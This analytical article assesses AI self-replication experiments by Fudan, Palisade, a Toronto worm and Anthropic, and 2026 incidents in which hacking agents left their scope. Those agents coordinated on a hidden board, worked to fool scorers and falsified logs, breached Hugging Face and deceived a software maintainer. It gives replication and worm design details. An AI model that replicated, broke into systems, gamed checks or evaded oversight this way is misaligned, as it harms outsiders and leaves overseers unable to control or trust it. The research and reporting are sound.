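RepliBench, UK AISI's 2025 set of tests, scores each replication skill separately and doesn't test whether a model can combine them. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, passed 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The bar was fairly low, since a model needed only a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A success rate of one in 15 roughly meets it, because 1 − (14/15)¹⁰ is about 50%. At that rate, five steps in a row would all work about once in 760,000 tries. The true rates were presumably much higher on many tasks, but a pass shows that a model has a skill at all and is little evidence of whether an agent could rely on it.

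Scores rose quickly. UK AISI's own measure of replication skills went from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had AI agents carry out the whole copying process. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes their first test, in which they told one model from Meta and one from Alibaba to copy themselves. The Meta model made a working copy in five of ten trials, and the Alibaba model in nine of ten.

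The group's larger study from March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covers 32 systems with ten trials each, and 11 of the systems succeeded. The agent had to log in to a second device, transfer its code and weights, start the model and then start the agent program that takes instructions. The researchers counted a success only if both were running on the new device and responding. They also wanted a copy that did not depend on the original, a stricter requirement than in some later experiments, so they mostly chose open-weight models, whose weights the agent could transfer.

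Success rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are very rough because each model had only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google, which had tested their own models on parts of the same job and seen them fail most of the tests. The models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards. The scaffolding may explain some of the difference, because Fudan's made the model write down what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. But the two companies had published too little about their own scaffolding for anyone to check.

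The Fudan group also tried target devices with missing software, restricted network connections or too little disk space, and some attempts still succeeded. The agents dealt with obstacles that nobody had prepared them for, sometimes by killing programs that got in the way. In another test, the researchers told an agent to avoid being shut down, and it sometimes succeeded.

However, the agent already had access to the target device, which was a simulated machine on the researchers' own server. System administrators routinely install software on computers they can log in to and run several copies of a program. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a test based on this kind of work, in which the agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. This can properly involve starting more copies of itself. In a newer version of the test, an automated process periodically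 removes some of the running services to free up resources. The risk the paper describes comes from agents that copy themselves beyond their quota or against instructions.

Copying alone is therefore poor evidence of danger. An owner who finds 40 unwanted copies on his own cluster can delete them. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on such a cluster in their September 2025 paper *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, and over half the models tried to copy themselves when the researchers put the service under pressure. This result shows what agents tend to do, but not whether they could get onto anyone else's computers.

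### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues believe that Palisade's agents were the first to break into a machine and then copy a complete model and its scaffolding onto it. They ran more than 1,000 trials, most of them on a single GPU server divided into two containers, which behave like separate computers. One container held the agent, and the other ran a web application with one planted flaw. The application also stored the login details for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do, so an agent that exploited the flaw could take over the whole machine.

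A run counted as successful if the new copy of the model answered requests. The table gives results for the first target. The first two columns of figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took full control of target | Produced a working replica | Working replicas, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% | 14% |
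| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |

The success rate for Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released about nine months later in February 2026. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4 over seven months.

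Nearly all the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 came in moving large files and getting software to run. Opus 4 already took control of the target in all 36 runs, but it got the model weights onto the target in only 8 and had a working replica in 2. Opus 4.6 transferred the weights in 35 of 36. The flaw was so easy to exploit that the test could not measure whether the Claude models had also become better hackers. This matters for the premise that hacking skill is arriving ahead of general competence, because on Palisade's targets the newer models gained most at ordinary computer administration, which the older ones had lacked.

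Open-weight and closed models are harder to compare because their setups differed. Opus and GPT did the whole job in one session. The Qwen models had smaller context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so Air and colleagues had one agent break in and then start a second agent to do the copying. In half of the runs in which Qwen3.5-122B took control of the machine, the second agent never started. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to full context windows and slow file transfers. Better scaffolding might fix both problems, and the researchers did not tune the scaffolding or the models for the task.

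Refusals also complicate the comparison. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both produced a replica in 33% of the runs they didn't refuse, but GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs. When refusals are counted, the rates are 15% for GPT-5.4 and 27% for Qwen. The rate without refusals is the better guide to what a criminal could do with Qwen, because anyone who has an open-weight model can train the refusals out. The rate over all runs is more relevant to GPT-5.4, since its users can't retrain it this way and OpenAI may notice the attempts and close the account.

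The 81% also applies only to the first generation of such a worm. Later generations would be weaker, because Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of itself. Qwen would carry out the next attack, and its success rate on the first target was 19%.

### From one copy to the next

In the first of two tests of longer chains, Palisade saved a successful replica of Qwen3.5-122B and used it to attack a second target with a different flaw, then repeated this for a third. The success rates were 19%, 9% and 6%. The replicas still broke in nearly every time, and most failures again happened during copying.

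The researchers started each hop from a replica that already worked, so each rate applies to a single hop. At these rates, a chain would complete all three hops without help about once in 900 starts. But a worm can try many targets. For R to exceed 1, a replica that succeeds on 9% of its attempts must attack more than 11 comparable machines before it is removed, and it may not find that many.

Air and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent, rather than the researchers' software, had to launch its successor. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

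The second test was closer to a real worm. The researchers rented virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, transferred its weights and scaffolding there, and started a copy with the same prompt. That copy did the same in Finland, and the next one did so in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop, and nobody intervened. The researchers then stopped it, although the last replica was working and could have continued.

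Each of the four machines had a suitable data-centre GPU, and each of the three targets had a planted flaw. The researchers set up every machine so that the next target appeared under the same name, so the agent always knew where to go. One completed chain shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't establish a success rate. If each hop had a 33% chance of success, the rate the same model achieved on the single target, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

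### Choosing among many machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the Toronto group's worm, which had to find its own targets. The researchers released it on a simulated company network with 33 hosts (machines it could attack), including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and household-style devices. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others or their flaws, then ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

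The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and they did not retrain it. They put their effort into the scaffolding, because small models lose track of long tasks. A small model may forget a password it found earlier, repeat an attack that has already failed, or try to raise its permissions on a machine before it has any access. The scaffolding divided the attack into phases and checked that the agent had finished each one before letting it start the next. Within each phase, separate calls to the model proposed a plan, compared it with past failures, chose an action, summarized the result and judged whether the agent was making progress. The agent could also use a library of hacking guidance and a database of known flaws.

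Replicas worked together. Each one reserved a target before attacking it, and they shared any passwords they found.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts (70%) and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but they divided the 23.1 hosts by the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities instead of by all 33 hosts.

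Only 44% of single attempts gained full control of the target. The worm's totals were higher because other replicas could try again. In about two-thirds of the failures, the agent picked a suitable method but wrote faulty attack code, such as code with a misplaced quotation mark. In another quarter, it recognized the type of flaw but couldn't find the component that contained it. The worm succeeded 72% of the time at raising its permissions on Linux machines, but it did poorly at raising them on Windows and at attacking web applications.

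In the newsletter Import AI, Clark calculated a success rate of about 37% for a full attack, which also refers to this worm. The calculation uses a 53% success rate for break-ins rather than 44% because it relies on averages that give every host equal weight. The 44% rate is lower because it counts every attempt, and difficult hosts attract more attempts.

The worm was also slow. If 44% of its attempts succeeded and it compromised 23.1 hosts, it made only about 52 attempts in a week, or fewer than two per host. It gained a new replica about every eight hours, whereas Palisade's agent needed less than one hour per hop on a target it already knew about. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, although copies that freely make more copies should multiply faster and faster. A network of 33 hosts is probably too small to test this well, since about five doublings would fill it.

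Guan and colleagues also planted three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published material about them, including instructions for exploiting two, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It needed only this material, with no update from its maker. But the researchers had put the material where the worm could find it, and they had not blocked a way in that it already had, so the test covers only part of what an agent would need to keep spreading after a patch.

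The worm several times changed parts of its own code that were meant to contain it, though the researchers had placed their main controls outside the machines it could reach.

### What made the Toronto network easy

Every host on the network had at least one flaw that the worm could in principle exploit. Guan and colleagues call this density of flaws artificial. They chose it to test whether the worm could reason about realistic flaws, not whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones. No host had antivirus software, an active firewall or other defences that would respond to an attack, and nobody cleaned a machine after the worm had taken it. The researchers also left out features for hiding the worm or making it hard to remove, partly to make their work less useful to criminals.

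The most important simplification is that, in the week-long runs, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of their own GPUs instead of on hijacked machines. They did this because they had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. When the worm took over one of the five hosts that stood in for GPU machines, it started another replica there but did not have to set up the model.

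The researchers tested that step separately, on machines with real GPUs, and the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining AI worm is already possible. Their two experiments make this plausible, but neither involved a worm running on stolen processors for a week. A worm that depended on the first few GPUs it found would also have to share them among all its replicas, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their measured speeds optimistic.

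The researchers have withheld the model's name, the worm's code and much of the scaffolding design to avoid helping attackers. This precaution is reasonable, but it means other researchers have to request access before they can repeat the work. The paper was still under peer review when it was released.

Different steps looked hardest in the Toronto and Palisade experiments, and in each case it was the step that the researchers had done less to help with. Palisade used very easy flaws, and its models usually broke in but then often failed to copy themselves. The Toronto worm failed most often at breaking in, and copied itself to 88% of the hosts it had taken. Guan and colleagues had given it ready-made tools for copying, because the model kept making errors when it had to install the software by itself. An agent on the internet would get no such help with either step.

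### Cheap devices

In its study of 12 October 2026, Anthropic examined whether a small model could spread through household electronics. The experiment with television boxes described earlier showed that a model could run slowly on such hardware if enough boxes shared the work. Two other experiments tested installation and spread.

In the installation test, a model had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Qwen3.5-9B, which has only about 9 billion weights, succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types, including Macs, gaming graphics cards and small Jetson computers. This is better evidence than Palisade's that a model can cope with varied machines, because Palisade's targets all had similar data-centre GPUs. However, the test involved no hacking, so it is evidence only about installation.

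To test spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and placed a worm on one of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the sequence, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

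Reuters gives a slightly different account. Its story, which The Straits Times ran as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, reports that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" succeeded. Both accounts can be true if the stronger models were closed ones.

Getting into the machines required almost no skill because they had an open port that accepted commands without a password, as some cheap Android boxes do when they leave the factory. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, quotes Anthropic calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success". It also reports that the small model that GLM-5.2 installed from its separate server was a Llama model.

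If GLM-5.2 did stay on that server, it never copied itself. The worm's code moved from device to device but relied on the model, so whoever controlled the server could have stopped every copy by switching it off. The study's two most striking results also came from different models. Gemma ran on real television boxes but did not spread to them by itself. GLM-5.2 spread the worm across imitation devices, but it is far too large to run on the real ones. Anthropic projects that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, but that would be on a test in which the devices were left open to attack.

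### Objections from outside

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed Anthropic's claim. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support the headline. He pointed out that the researchers' software had launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login.

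The complaint about the instructions seems the weakest, because a criminal would give the same ones, and researchers have to ask an agent to try if they want to test what it can do. The missing login matters much more, because real devices vary in how well their owners have secured them, and the test could not measure how many a worm would get into. The launching software also matters if it did work that a worm would have to do itself. Palisade's researchers had the same problem in most of their trials and ran separate tests without that help, which succeeded less often than the best of the ordinary trials.

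Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech botnet researcher, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to arrive, but he thinks the term fits Anthropic's experiments badly. An ordinary worm puts an exact copy of itself on each infected machine, and that machine can spread the worm further. In Anthropic's scheme, the model may be split across many devices, and no single device holds a complete agent. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to resemble a dropper, a small program that gets onto a device and then installs other code. The small program on each device would take its instructions from elsewhere in the network.

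This description fits the television-box scheme and the Toronto worm on machines without a GPU, but not the Palisade chain, in which every machine received the full weights and could carry on alone. Defenders could stop many droppers at once by wiping the machines that run the model, but to stop a chain of full copies they would have to find every one.

Bailey also notes that worms can already change their own code and behaviour to avoid recognition. He thinks an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. Anthropic did not attempt this, and the closest it came was having copies pass notes to their successors. Bailey's objection seems too strong if he means that even a change in behaviour requires retraining. The Toronto worm wrote different attack code for different targets without any change to its model, and Palisade's replicas varied in how they transferred files and set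 up software. Retraining would matter more if an agent had to acquire skills its model lacked altogether.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has not publicly shown a replicator spreading by itself among real consumer devices, according to Centrum.cz. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres either. Anthropic suggests that future systems could target the processors in those centres, which would make the systems much faster. Palisade's chain did cross data-centre machines, but Palisade had rented them for the experiment and put the security flaws there itself.

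### The links that remain untested

Laboratory experiments have now demonstrated nearly every step from finding a machine to having the new copy attack another, but none has combined all the steps in one run with realistic targets. The intercontinental chain came closest on copying, since each replica ran its own model, but it did not have to search for its targets. The Toronto worm found its own targets but relied on the researchers' GPUs.

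We mostly don't know what happens after a worm leaves the laboratory. Nobody has measured how quickly an agent could find machines on the open internet that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, and researchers could not responsibly test this by attacking strangers' computers. It would be easier to test whether an agent can survive attempts to remove it. A second team could wipe infected hosts and patch flaws on a network like Toronto's while the worm was running, which would give a first estimate of *L*, the time a replica survives. Until then, the success rates mainly describe how well agents copy themselves when nobody tries to stop them.

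The table sets out what each group tested. "Separate tasks" means that a model practised the skill outside a complete attack.

| Link in the chain | RepliBench | Fudan | Palisade | Toronto | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target | No | No | No, target named | Yes, on a 33-host network | Yes, among eight machines |
| Break in | No domain of its own | No, access given | Yes, one easy flaw per target | Yes, without active defences | Barely, no login needed |
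| Transfer a model and get it running | Separate tasks | Yes | Yes, but closed models installed Qwen | Yes, in a separate test | Yes, but reportedly a smaller model |
| Have the new copy attack another machine | No | No | Yes, up to three hops | Yes, using the researchers' GPUs | Yes, reportedly using an outside server |
| Find suitable machines on the open internet | No | No | No | No | No |
| Survive attempts at removal | Separate tasks | Only avoiding a shutdown, as instructed | No | No | No |
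| Find a new way in after defenders close the old one | No | No | No | No, though it used newly published flaws | No |

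## Do agents attack or spread without being told to?

The researchers in these experiments told their agents to break in and spread, so the results measure capability, which is what an agent can do when asked. They don't measure propensity, which is what an agent tends to do unasked. A criminal or a government has to direct an agent that has only the capability, but an agent with both could attack whenever it found an opening. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as critical and treats the model's propensity as a separate question. The model's safeguards have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself.

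Most of the evidence on whether agents attack or spread without being told to comes from accidents in 2026, when agents working on hacking exercises attacked real systems outside the exercise. Because these agents had been told to hack something, the accidents show how far an agent will exceed its instructions, but are weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

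In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise names a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran the agents in separate closed environments without direct internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so it could measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reports that about 95% of the agents in the later attack used an internal research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

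ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the named flaw, which makes those exercises impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one: (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

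The message board began in May, when an agent in training left a note in a shared store of software packages asking for a file it couldn't reach. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which wiped the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response had not yet realized that the agents were communicating.

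A new board appeared within about a day. The agents took less than four hours to work out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags that first night and received full marks.

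Instead, the agents spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, all of them small tests.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next morning it found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers. OpenAI says they went from one foothold to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle data for Hugging Face's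 users, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part.

### What the agents wanted

METR's investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts (an agent could have several motives). The scorer was the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and solutions for roughly 30%. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions more. The split is uncertain because METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to classify the motives, and had no time to check the labels carefully. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

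The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

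This is hard to turn into a single measure of propensity. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, so no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Those 533 weren't a random sample, since agents usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat. Still, the gap suggests that the example of other agents strongly influenced whether an agent joined. If so, tests of one agent at a time would underestimate what a large group might do.

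### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones that had been coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of those agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working and waited, and one told the board that this line of work was no longer viable. Others went back to attacking OpenAI's package store.

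Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, a day after another alarm in its systems. Its staff had first noticed the agents' messages about eight weeks earlier. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and by 25 July had ended all training and use of the research model. On 29 July, staff found and shut down a version of a related model that they had overlooked.

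Cleaning this up was much easier than cleaning up an AI worm would be. Every agent ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and neither investigation describes an agent copying its weights elsewhere. The agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers to receive their commands, but it contained no model and was useless without the agents.

The agents also showed little concern for their own survival. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the other agents. This is some evidence against a drive to persist, though a population can spread even if none of its members care about their own survival.

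The access the agents had gained did outlast them. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and tools that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. A later group also rediscovered the message board. Ending an agent's run therefore didn't undo its work, and agents using a different model could continue it.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

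On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents during hacking exercises. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic's later assessment says this scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts offered no comparable opportunity, so dividing four by 481 million would not measure Claude's propensity to break into real systems.

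All four exercises came from the same outside contractor. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't state which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, and it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before settling on a free email service. The package ran on 15 systems that had installed it, but it didn't copy itself from one to the next. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

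The other three cases differ in what the model seems to have understood:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model tested whether it was on the real internet, wrongly decided that it was in a replica, and broke into unrelated accounts. It stopped when it realized its mistake.
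- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from midway points in the transcript, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded more to such changes, and went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

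Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned and describes recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing with the task. But it found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which some agents began to target real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

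Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them.

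Most of the 19 actions were part of one attempt by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI called the attempt its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

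An alert about unusual traffic led staff to the agent, and within an hour they had ended every run. UK AISI says that no agent escaped its closed environment or attacked UK AISI's own systems. Errors in the instructions had led some agents to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. The task named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but OpenAI's own account of the tests notes that the agents had no explicit rules on how to use the open internet.

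### Simulated attacks

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports UK AISI's simulated tests of an early version of Astra with its hacking filters off. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its scope, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

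These results and OpenAI's system card for Astra can both be true, although they appear to conflict. OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The share of runs with a completed attack equals the share in which the model tries one, multiplied by its success rate when it tries. If Astra and Sol tried equally often, Astra would produce UK AISI's result by succeeding 4.6 times as often when it tried. Its higher score may therefore reflect capability, propensity or some of each. Astra must still have tried in at least 29.2% of runs, because it completed an attack in that share.

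Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports that in independent tests, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it. This behavior is harder to attribute to skill.

Anthropic tried to measure propensity directly by rebuilding parts of the July incidents as tests. In the test based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote first that their surroundings were simulated. This was correct, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real network.

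In another Anthropic test, from August 2026, coding agents used self-replicating malware against each other. Of these cases, this one is the most directly related to worms. However, copying the malware does not necessarily copy the agent, and the test is evidence of propensity only to the extent that the agents chose the malware themselves.

### Scope, copying and persistence

The table applies the same four questions to each case. A dash marks a question that the published accounts leave open.

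| Case | Left its assigned scope? | Copied itself? | Persisted after discovery? | Resisted being stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face attack | Yes, often knowingly | None reported | Yes, within OpenAI's systems, until the shutdown | Evaded automated checks, but no reported resistance to the shutdown |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | Yes | No | Not tested, found later in transcripts | — |
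| Opus 4.7, company with the same name | Yes, but assumed the target was allowed | No | Not tested, found later in transcripts | — |
| Anthropic's internal model | Yes | No | Not tested, found later in transcripts | No, it stopped by itself |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Yes | No | Not tested, found later in transcripts | No, it had tried to abort the task |
| UK AISI's 122 runs | Yes, in 10 runs | None reported, but left accounts for other agents | Yes, one agent after a public challenge | None reported |
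| UK AISI's simulated attacks | Yes, in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of Sol's | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's malware test | — | The malware did | — | — |

The absence of self-copying is only limited reassurance, because the agents had no obvious need for it. OpenAI's agents were already running alongside thousands of others, and extra copies of Claude would not obviously have helped it find a flag. Tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that models are more likely to copy themselves when doing so helps with the task. An agent that breaks into real networks to finish an exercise might also copy itself for that purpose, if it had access to its own weights and a deadline it could not meet alone. No incident so far has put an agent in that position.

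The evidence for the last column is also limited. Agents did not resist when Hugging Face and UK AISI cut them off, but they seem to have had little warning and no way to keep running. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### Negligence, training or misalignment

Guerrero-Saade, an outside critic, calls the Hugging Face attack negligence. OpenAI's own timeline supports him, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. If negligence is the main cause, incidents should become rare once developers isolate their tests and respond to alarms, even as models improve. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

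OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that an agent's setup affects how likely it is to attack. When researchers gave the agents the same instructions and software that OpenAI's customers' agents use, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. That result is preliminary, and it provides little reassurance about agents whose operators leave those instructions out.

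Lax supervision alone doesn't explain why models behave differently under the same conditions. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and Sol the same freedom, and Mythos 5 abused it seven times as often. The numbers are small, though, and some of the difference could be due to skill.

Misra, another commentator, says that the agents did what their training had rewarded. If so, misbehaviour should increase during training wherever cheating is rewarded, and fall when developers repair the faulty tasks. OpenAI found that training had rewarded one agent for cheating. The agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. OpenAI also found that, over part of one training run for the research model, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often.

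Anthropic's evidence supports this view less clearly. The company found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. This reasoning did not become more common during training, although adding more alignment training reduced it. The agents' generosity on the message board is also hard to explain on this view, since some of them gave up their own chance of a passing score. OpenAI attributes this to having trained its models to work in teams, a habit they carried over to strangers.

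Amodei, by contrast, sees the attack as misalignment that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. His view could hold even if newer models attack less often, because expected damage depends on both the frequency of attacks and the harm each one does. In Anthropic's tests, the frequency fell from 80% to 30%, a factor of about 2.7, so a newer model that could do three times the damage per attack would still be more dangerous. If he is right, agents will keep trying to leave their assigned scope even in well-sealed tests, and each containment failure will tend to do more damage than the last.

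These explanations can all be partly true. Faulty rewards may have produced the misalignment, and negligence then gave the agents access to other people's computers. But the explanations predict different things about failed attempts. Better isolation would reduce the number of successful attacks whatever the cause, so a year with few of them would not refute Amodei. Counting blocked attempts would be more informative, because it would show whether the agents had changed or only their surroundings.

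The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into whether such behaviour stems from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

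## Who might release such an agent, and is that misuse or loss of control?

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI did not intend their agents to attack outsiders. A state or a criminal group would release a hacking agent on purpose, which is misuse, but it might also be unable to stop the agent later. Some operators may prefer an agent that nobody can stop.

### States

States already use cyberattacks to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, because disrupting civilian life gives them leverage over other governments. Dubber and Lazar expect military agents to have the same targets. The deterrent for smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons would be a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate by itself if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut off its internet.

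In one of their examples, a state tells an agent to disrupt an election abroad, without choosing which server to attack or when. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network and learns from internal documents that the commission prints its voter rolls a week before the vote. It wipes the registration data and the backups eight days before the vote, while the commission still has no printed copy.

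A state may want such an agent to have no contact with its operators, since messages could expose the agent and the operators, and an enemy could block the messages or send false orders. But without contact, the operators couldn't recall the agent. They could set an expiry date in advance, as Stuxnet's makers did, but that would not help if the agent went wrong before then.

A dead hand would be even harder to recall. In the earlier extortion example, the replicas shut down when the gang's server stopped responding. A dead hand would have to treat lost contact as a possible reason to attack, so an ordinary network failure might set it off.

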